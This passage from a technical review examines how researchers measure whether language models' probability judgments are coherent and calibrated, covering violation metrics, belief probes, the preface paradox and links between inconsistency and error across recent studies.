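v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers with 0 or 1. A test fails if v is above 0.129. This threshold corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations, the limit of a 99% confidence interval, for a forecaster with 400 runs. The number 400 is a choice about how strict the test should be rather than an estimate of how much any model's answers fluctuate, so the threshold is not a measured noise floor.

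The two metrics give similar failure rates on simple rules, but their rates differ more on rules that involve more answers. On prediction-market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation tests by the arbitrage metric and 61% by the frequentist metric, compared with 47% and 69% of the total probability tests. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the metric and the threshold.

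### Comparing the scores on two pairs

Suppose one model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so each misses the correct total of 1 by 0.1.

| Score | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.89, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sure loss per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guaranteed gain in Brier score | 0.005 | 0.005 |
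| Arbitrage metric (guaranteed gain in log score) | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The first three scores depend only on the size of the gap. The arbitrage metric is almost six times as large for (0.89, 0.01) as for (0.5, 0.6) because the log score depends on ratios. The first pair implies a probability of either 0.11 or 0.01 that the claim is false, and these differ by a factor of eleven. For the second pair, the two estimates are 0.5 and 0.6, which differ by a factor of only 1.2. The frequentist metric is also higher for (0.89, 0.01), because a simulation makes smaller errors when an event is rare.

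This extra sensitivity is useful for rare events with serious consequences. If engineers close a dam when its probability of failure exceeds 0.05, estimates of 0.01 and 0.11 lead to opposite decisions, while 0.5 and 0.6 lead to the same one. With a cut-off of 0.55, only the second pair leads to opposite decisions, so the absolute deviation or the sure loss would be a better measure than a score that gives so much weight to small probabilities.

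The arbitrage metric also has no upper limit. If a model gives a probability of 1 to both a claim and its negation, V is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. The sure loss for the same answers is 0.5. Extreme answers do occur. In Chen and Li's tests, Jev gave a probability of 0 to a possible outcome in 20 of 990 distributions, although its yes-or-no answers in the study by Li, He and Li were all between 0.01 and 0.99.

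A score based on probabilities alone cannot show whether an inconsistency changes a decision. Chen and Li asked about the same event as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options. In one case the correct probability was 0.694, and Jev gave 0.84 and 0.97. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, a model should answer only when its probability is at least 0.90. Jev would therefore decline at 0.84 but answer at 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.306.

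Across 1,000 cases, Jev's two probabilities differed by an average of 0.19, and the decision changed in 32.8% of cases. For a post-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, the average difference was 0.11, but the decision changed in 34.2%. The base version had the largest average difference, 0.21, but its decision never changed because its probabilities were never high enough to justify an answer.

### Coherence and calibration

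As the example with the 100 claims showed, calibrated answers can still be incoherent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which half the claims are true. When asked whether a claim is true, the model gives a probability of 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. When asked whether a claim is false, it always gives 0.5. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 for each true claim and 0.5 for each false one, when they should add up to 1.

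These totals average 1, and Kato proves that if a model is calibrated on every form of a question, its average answers must be coherent. This holds because the average answer to each form equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies obey the rules of probability.

If a model's average answers break a rule of probability, we can tell that it is poorly calibrated without knowing the correct answers. When Li, He and Li asked Jev about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The labels' frequencies can't add up to more than 1, so Jev's answers were too high by an average of at least 0.14 / 3, or about 0.05.

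Sometimes the individual answers prove poor calibration although the averages are coherent. In another of Kato's examples, a model gives each of these four pairs of answers a quarter of the time:

| Probability of the claim | Probability of its negation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

The totals again average 1. But if the answers about the claim are calibrated, every claim given 0 is false and every claim given 1 is true. Negations given 0.75 are then always true, instead of 75% of the time, and negations given 0.25 are never true. Whatever the correct labels are, the average calibration error over the two forms is at least 1/16.

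The average distance from coherence in this example is 3/16, measured as the average change per answer. Reporting this distance as the calibration error would overstate, by a factor of three, the error that can be proved from the answers. In Kato's first example, where both forms were perfectly calibrated, the distance is larger, 1/4, even though the calibration error is zero.

Kato computed lower bounds of this kind for four predictors, including Jev, on two sets of texts. One of the eight combinations of predictor and text set did not qualify for the main test after a pilot. For the other seven, the lower bounds on average calibration error ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. A bound of zero would not have shown that a predictor was calibrated, since coherent answers can still be badly calibrated.

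*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) measures coherence and calibration separately for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It compares three measures of the model's confidence in an answer: a number the model wrote, the probability of the word "true" relative to "false", and the share of 16 sampled replies that gave the same answer. On short factual questions, the calibration error was 0.778 for written numbers, 0.700 for word probabilities and 0.251 for sampling.

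Sampling had the lowest calibration error of the readouts, but it broke one of the coherence rules most often. The rule concerned questions with two steps, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" A model's confidence in its answer should not fall when it learns who the director is, but with sampling it fell in 31% of cases. Written confidence looked coherent on this rule simply because it was nearly always close to 1. It did badly on a different rule, which is that at most one of the different answers to a question can be right. The total of the written confidences in those answers differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

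The 31% probably overstates the model's incoherence. With only 16 samples, some of the falls must be due to chance. The rule also isn't valid for a model that is wrong about the first step. A model that has the wrong director in mind, but knows who that person's spouse is, can coherently become less confident when it learns the real director's name.

Coherence and accuracy can also rank models differently. Chen and Li built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. When asked to divide its probability among all the categories, Kev, a model of the same type as Jev that runs on a user's own hardware, had the smallest average error, slightly ahead of Jev. But when Kev was asked separately about an event and its negation, its two probabilities added up to more than 1 in every pair, by an average of 0.51. Jev's totals differed from 1 by an average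 of 0.09. However, accuracy was measured on questions about complete distributions and coherence on yes-or-no questions, so Kev may just be much worse at yes-or-no questions.

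## When does a violation show inconsistent beliefs rather than a flawed test?

Inconsistent beliefs are only one possible cause of a measured violation. The model's answers may vary at random, the readout may distort them, or the model may misread the question. The rule may not hold for the questions, or the context may have changed the correct answer. Researchers can test each explanation with extra questions or comparisons.

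### The Jev and Qwen study

In September 2026, Li, He and Li tested several of these explanations on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 100 NLI pairs and 60 medical research questions with passages from the relevant papers. Each of these 160 texts had exactly one of three labels, such as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked which label was right.

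The 480 pairs of a statement and its negation come from 160 texts with three labels each. The average violation was 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's first-word probabilities and 0.122 for Qwen's written probabilities. The table shows the results of three checks on the gap between Jev and Qwen's first-word probabilities.

| Comparison | Pairs | Jev | Qwen, first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 480 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
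| Jev's two repeats averaged | 480 | 0.063 | 0.293 |
| Both models similarly confident | 253 | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Double negations removed | 320 | 0.057 | 0.385 |

The check on confidence is necessary because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds turns 0.50 into 0.62, but 0.98 into only 0.99. A more confident model can therefore look more coherent than it is. To rule this out, Li, He and Li compared only pairs where the two models' probabilities for the statement were within 0.10 of each other. The gap between the models was still 0.229, the same as for all pairs.

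Among Jev's own answers, violations were smaller when it was confident. They averaged 0.018 when its probability for the statement was below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 0.142 when it was close to 0.5. Qwen's first-word violations were about as large when it was confident (0.272) as when it was not (0.296).

### Random variation

Suppose a model is coherent on average but its answers fluctuate, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 + e, where e is random noise. Asking both questions again gives a new, independent value of e. The difference between the two values is typically √2 times as large as e, so dividing the average size of the change in the sum by √2 gives the noise floor. If the sum is 1.03 the first time and 0.99 the second, the pair contributes 0.04/√2, or about 0.028, to that average.

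Random variation between repeats explains little of either model's incoherence. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its violation. Averaging the two repeats would have reduced a violation caused by noise, but Jev's violation fell only from 0.064 to 0.063. For Qwen's first-word probabilities, the noise floor was 0.006 on a sample of 20 texts.

### The readout

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. For Qwen, they added up to 0.74 on average with first-word probabilities and to 1.05 with written numbers. Because the two readouts erred in opposite directions, at least one of them must add an error of its own.

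Comparing a model's answers to the positive and negated forms of a question helps to locate the error. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent model's probabilities for "the label is X" must average 1/3 across the labels, and those for "the label is not X" must average 2/3.

| Form of question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
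| The label is not X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | not asked |

The first-word readout gave too little probability to "yes" on every form of question. For example, the statement that the entailment label applied got an average probability of 0.11, but its negation got only 0.42. A model that is nearly sure a label is wrong should give its negation a high probability. Li, He and Li suspect that the low probabilities come from the way the readout handles such questions rather than from uncertainty about the label.

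Written numbers can also mislead, because a model that keeps repeating a few values can look precisely coherent. Qwen used only eight distinct values in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05, which add up to exactly 1. Only 11.9% of Qwen's pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from 1, compared with 19.0% of Jev's, but Qwen's conflicts tended to be large, and its average violation was almost twice Jev's.

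### Misread wording

A model that misreads a negated question can give conflicting answers without having conflicting beliefs. "The label is not contradiction" is a double negative, since contradiction already means that something is false. Li, He and Li therefore repeated the comparison without the two labels with this meaning. Qwen's first-word violation rose from 0.293 to 0.385 because the model had been most coherent on those labels, so misread double negatives can't explain its incoherence.

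General sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" mean the same thing here, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by an average of 0.060, almost as much as its 0.064 violation of the negation rule. The study included no ordinary paraphrases, and another audit of Jev found that negation caused no larger violations than rewording did. Part of the 0.064 may therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than from mishandling negation. That part would still be an inconsistency, but under the paraphrase rule.

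### Rules that do not hold for the questions

Jev's developer warns that answers to separate questions need not fit together, because a yes-or-no question is answered on its own, while a multiple-choice question is answered relative to its options. For example, an email can be both urgent and a complaint, so the probabilities of these two labels may add up to more than 1. Li, He and Li avoided this problem by defining the three labels in every question and stating that exactly one applies, so the rules follow from the text of the questions.

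Despite that instruction, Jev might have judged whether each label was defensible. For one of the NLI pairs, 60 of 100 annotators chose contradiction and 37 chose neutral, so both labels are defensible. If this explained Jev's violations, they should be larger where annotators disagree more. The correlation between disagreement and violation size was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, although 100 pairs are too few to exclude a modest effect. For Qwen's first-word readout, the correlation was 0.45.

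A test can also assume a belief that the model never formed. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which target it had picked. GPT-4o named a different number from the one it had named the turn before 43% of the time, and it changed its target at least once in every game, although its yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other.

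Luo and colleagues call this drift a lack of stable internal beliefs. But the model may never have picked a target, and each copy may have named one that fitted the conversation so far. In that case, the copies broke a rule that didn't apply. The drift stopped being a problem when the conversation contained the chosen target. The models in this test are from 2024 and 2025.

### Changes of context or role

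Two different answers conflict only if the same answer would be right in both contexts. New evidence or a new role can make a different answer right. For example, a model playing a doctor from 1800 may deny that germs cause disease, then affirm it after the role-play ends.

The model's own reasoning also changes the context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike, and differences in the reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case. Two chats with the same model can therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts.

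Whether conflicting answers show inconsistent beliefs depends on what holds the beliefs. If it is the model (its fixed set of weights), conflicting answers in two chats show inconsistency. If it is an instance (the weights together with the text of one chat), only conflicting answers within the same chat do. Smolin and Wilder leave the question open, but they found that answers from one chat usually still helped to predict answers in another, so instances of a model have much in common.

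Jev's average violation was 0.064 whether Li, He and Li sent the ten questions separately or in a single request. By contrast, the language models described earlier gave much more coherent answers when all the questions were in one chat.

### Beliefs read from internal states

Some researchers try to read a model's beliefs from its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) instead of its answers. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. A violation can then come from an error in the probe rather than from inconsistent beliefs in the model.

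Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Training it on some other negated sentences did not fix this. The probe had apparently found a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without negation.

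Even a probe trained to be coherent may track something other than belief. One method searches, without labels, for a feature that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, and argue that many features other than belief are coherent. For example, "true in 1900" obeys the same logical rules as "true".

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The probes distinguish true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities. In the paper, a model believes a statement if the probe gives "true" the highest probability of the three classes. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half were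 negated.

Dies and colleagues tested coherence by comparing a model's probabilities for a believed statement P, for another statement x that the model did not reject, and for "Given x, P". For each model and subject, at most 0.21% of these combinations were exactly coherent. The researchers also measured each combination's distance from coherence, which is the typical change per probability (the root mean square) needed to make it coherent. But the median distance was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

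Exact coherence is rare because the rules allow little error. Let T and F be the probabilities that P is true and false, and let T′ and F′ be the same probabilities for "Given x, P". Let f be the probability that x is false.

1. In the three-valued logic that the researchers adopted, "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false.
2. T′ therefore cannot exceed T, and F′ cannot exceed F.
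3. The differences T − T′ and F − F′ together cannot exceed f, since the truth values differ only when x is false.

If f is 0.01, for instance, T′ must lie between T − 0.01 and T, so probes that give 0.90 to P and 0.91 to "Given x, P" fail. Errors of this size are almost inevitable because the two probes are trained separately. But changing the figures by about 0.01 can restore coherence, so the distance is small.

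These inequalities also differ from the usual rules of conditional probability. Learning that the street is wet normally makes rain more probable, but the inequalities require "Given that the street is wet, it is raining" to be no more probable than "it is raining". A model that judged the sentence in the usual way could break this rule and still be reasonable.

Near-coherence is not strong evidence of a coherent model either. The probes were trained on correct labels, which are coherent, so part of the coherence may come from the labels. The distances were also larger with a simpler type of probe.

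### Stability of beliefs

A belief with high probability can still be fragile. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo then conflicts with a statement it has not rejected. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as the share of non-rejected statements x for which the probability of "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability the probe gives to any of the model's beliefs on that subject.

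Average stability (the median across models) was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and challenged the model three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11 of them.

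Neither stability nor coherence guarantees that a belief is true. A false belief can survive every challenge, and a model should change its answer when given a good objection.

### The dispute over whether models have beliefs

If language models have no beliefs, their violations can't show inconsistent beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the sceptics confuse what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Humans evolved under selection for reproduction, but they still came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

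They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and also covers compound statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
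- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

All four are matters of degree, and people don't satisfy the second perfectly either. But some coherence is necessary. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that attributing beliefs to anyone makes no sense without it. On this view, occasional violations can show that a model has inconsistent beliefs, but if its answers on a subject conflict constantly, the better conclusion is that it has no beliefs about that subject.

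Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone, because language models did little besides produce text and had no clear preferences. Smolin and Wilder tried to do so, starting from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if assuming it has them lets us predict its actions well enough. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that case.

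Nine models judged 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts. In three they estimated how likely something was, and in the other 13 they made a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

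The statistical model gives each case one number, z, between 0 and 1. The probability that the language model chooses an action depends on z as

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

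Some of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. For example, in the first form, the model should act if the probability p of an event exceeds 1/3. In the second, missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model can take a bet that wins 2 if the event happens and loses 1 otherwise, which is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, treated the three forms almost alike.

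A model's beliefs may therefore be consistent even when its bets seem to conflict with its stated probabilities. A model that states a probability of 0.4 and then refuses this bet may have one stable degree of belief and be averse to risk.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their ranking measure is also a weak test of coherence, because a model could rank all the cases correctly even if its probabilities for each claim and its negation added up to 1.1 instead of 1.

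### Stated beliefs and decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain illness and, in a separate chat, asked them to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or decline to decide. If the stated probability is the belief on which the model bases its decision, it should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient has the illness. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should then provide no further information about who has the illness.

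This condition failed in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though often not much. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the illness reduced the average squared error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings.

Rounding could account for some violations. Suppose a model's beliefs about two patients are 0.28 and 0.32, and it reports both as 0.3. If it diagnoses illness above 0.3, it will diagnose only the second patient, even though its reports are identical. Its beliefs would be the same in both chats, and only its reports would be imprecise. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating each answer as a noisy measurement of the belief. For the best models, they found that a single stated probability had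 over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Agreement between beliefs and decisions is also different from coherence between probabilities, because a model may act on a belief that conflicts with its other beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues checked the rule of total probability on the same tasks, the models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this rule.

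### The preface paradox

Even real inconsistency between beliefs may be rational. In 1965, the logician David Makinson described an author who has carefully checked every claim in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so believes that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the author has good reasons for each.

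Suppose the book makes 500 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 99.3%. Including the belief that the book contains a mistake, the author has 501 beliefs, each with a probability of at least 0.99. These probabilities are coherent, so no bettor could exploit them, but a test that turns them into yes-or-no answers would report a contradiction.

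This contradiction proves that one of the 501 answers is wrong, but the author already expected that. Restoring consistency would mean giving up a belief that is at least 99% likely to be true.

The paradox can't excuse every contradiction. If k answers cannot all be true, at least one is false whatever happens, so in a coherent set the probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. If every answer has a probability of at least t, then

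k(1 − t) ≥ 1.

With t = 0.99, this requires at least 100 answers. With two answers, t can be at most 0.5, so a model that assigns a probability above 0.5 to both a claim and its negation is incoherent. Jev did so in 31 of the 480 pairs.

With three answers, t can be as high as 2/3. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three orders of height, from tallest to shortest: Ann, Bea, Cal; Bea, Cal, Ann; and Cal, Ann, Bea. The statements "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ann" are each true in two of the three orders, so each has a probability of 2/3. If the model answers yes to anything above 0.5, it will accept all three statements, although they contradict each other. A score based on labels counts this as a violation, but the sure loss is zero.

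When there are three possible labels, even two answers can conflict in this way. An NLI model might give a pair of sentences a probability of 0.4 for contradiction and 0.3 for each of the other labels, then give 0.4 to contradiction and 0.6 to neutral when the sentences are swapped. The probability of contradiction stays the same, as the symmetry rule requires, but the most probable label changes from contradiction to neutral, so the model's output labels break the rule. Some of the violations in the 2019 symmetry test may be of this kind, but counting them would require the probabilities behind the labels.

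## Does inconsistency pick out a model's wrong answers?

Inconsistency could help predict accuracy in two ways. Models that contradict themselves less might be more accurate overall, or the answers on which a single model contradicts itself might be the ones it gets wrong. Either could be true without the other. In tests so far, the link between consistency and accuracy across models ranges from strong to absent, depending on the rule and the models. Within a model, inconsistent answers are usually less accurate, but many wrong answers are consistent with the model's answers to related examples.

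### Comparing models

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency of language-model forecasters with their accuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some with prompts to reason step by step. The forecasters answered 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 that the researchers generated from news articles, all about events whose outcomes were already known. For each of their ten probability rules, the researchers correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

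| Rule | Arbitrage, markets | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, markets | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Disjunction in parts | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
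| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Conjunction plus disjunction | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Violations of the conditional probability rule tracked forecasting error best, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market questions by the arbitrage metric (the profit that a trader can guarantee against the forecaster). For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that handled negation better tended to be less accurate. The conditional rules were better guides to error, plausibly because a forecaster that always answers 0.5 satisfies the negation rule but breaks the conditional rules.

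These correlations may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so the conditional rules were a better guide to forecasting ability than the exam. But they computed 40 correlations from a small number of forecasters, so the highest ones are probably partly due to luck.

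The link between inconsistency and error looks weaker in newer forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports two consistency scores for 21 models, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings, on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. One score measures whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to about 1. All the models scored between 0.993 and 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest, had the worst Brier score (0.303, compared with 0.184 for the best model).

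The other score checks whether a model's probabilities are in the right order when one outcome implies another. For example, bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Scores ranged from 0.901 to 0.999. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.24, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 21 models. Grok-3-mini was the least consistent but had one of the better Brier scores, 0.189. However, all the models were given current market prices, which are already close to coherent, so a model that stayed near them would look consistent whatever its own ability.

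Another way to test the link is to make a model more accurate and see whether it also becomes more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 52,000 forecasting questions. The training rewarded accuracy and calibration, but not consistency. Across the ten rules of Paleka and colleagues, average violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and 4% on the frequentist metric. Consistency improved under most rules, and violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75% on the arbitrage metric, but violations of the negation rule, the simplest of the ten, rose by 46%.

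Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compares several ways of revising a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts. Two of them removed every measured inconsistency, but one improved the Brier score by 2.8% and the other worsened it by 4.0%.

Richardson and colleagues found that larger models are sometimes less consistent in the probabilities they assign to words. For example, a model should give a broad consequence a higher probability than the specific fact that implies it, and smaller models were more likely to do so. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the larger models worse reasoners, because they may simply distribute probability differently across related sentences.

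*Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's probability changes as it reasons. If the model updates rationally, the starting probability should not predict the direction of the change. A model that tends to become more confident in whatever it first believed breaks this rule. The paper measures such violations without using correct labels, and reports that the measure predicts accuracy on problems where labels are available.

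### Two routes to one probability

The most detailed evidence about individual answers comes from Potash's October 2026 test of seven models, which compared each model's direct answers with answers calculated from its other answers. The calculation combines a model's probabilities for an unstated cause, such as whether a news source is careful or which of three faults a machine has, with its probabilities for the claim given each cause. The residual is the direct answer minus the calculated one, with both expressed in log-odds. For example, a direct answer of 0.60 and a calculated answer of 0.65 have log-odds of 0.41 and 0.62, so the residual is −0.21. The results below use the residual's absolute value.

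A residual can come from random sensitivity to wording or from judgements that conflict under every wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". The calculation has three steps:

1. The variance of a question's three residuals, averaged over questions, gives σ². Its square root, σ, is the rewording noise.
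2. Each question's three residuals are averaged and squared, and the mean of these squares is taken over all questions.
3. An average of three noisy values still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3. Subtracting this and taking the square root gives the persistent residual.

For example, residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 show a persistent conflict, while residuals of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 average to zero and look like noise.

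| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Correlation with error | Error, residual up to 0.1 | Error, residual above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
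| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The errors in the last two columns are the average distances, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the correct probability. (GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had only two and four residuals above 0.5, so their figures in the last column are unreliable.)

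Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual and similar rewording noise, but Gemini's persistent residual was much larger. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove more of GLM's inconsistency than of Gemini's. The persistent residual was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. It mostly varied from question to question instead of leaning in one direction, so no fixed correction would remove it.

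Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation between residual and error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and answers with a residual above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a residual of at most 0.1. Someone who doesn't know the correct probabilities could therefore use the residual to decide which answers to check first.

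Part of this correlation is mechanical, as Potash points out. The residual can't exceed the combined errors of the two estimates, so a large residual requires a large error in at least one of them. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37.

Differences in difficulty probably explain some of the rest. Some questions state every probability as a number, while others use words such as "usually". Averaged over the models, the direct answers were off by 0.09 on the numerical questions and 0.69 on the verbal ones, and residuals were also generally larger on the verbal ones. The residual may therefore partly separate easy questions from hard ones, which a user could also do by checking whether the prompt contains numbers. The errors on verbal questions also include differences of interpretation,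 since the correct answer depends on the hidden number that "usually" stands for.

Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (pieces of text), about 400 and 500 per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. This comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing the three wordings of the same question is a better test because it keeps the difficulty constant. Answers to the wordings that prompted more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 for the seven models.

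In one case the residual showed what had gone wrong. A table showed how well 300 batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging, and which production line each came from. Technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose batteries did better with it than the other line's did. Potash asked for the probability that a battery picked at random would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. The correct answer is 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. The model answered every question about the separate production lines correctly, and combining those answers gave 0.605.

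### Putting the question in a new context

*Is This Your Final Answer?* tests whether an answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same when irrelevant context is added. The researchers put a sentence on a related topic before each question. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences. The score, C3, is 1 minus the normalised distance between the two distributions of answers, so it is 1 if the added sentences don't change the distribution.

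They compared C3 with three other signals: how often repeated answers to the same prompt agree (self-consistency), how often answers to paraphrases agree, and the model's stated confidence. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over 16 models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
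|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
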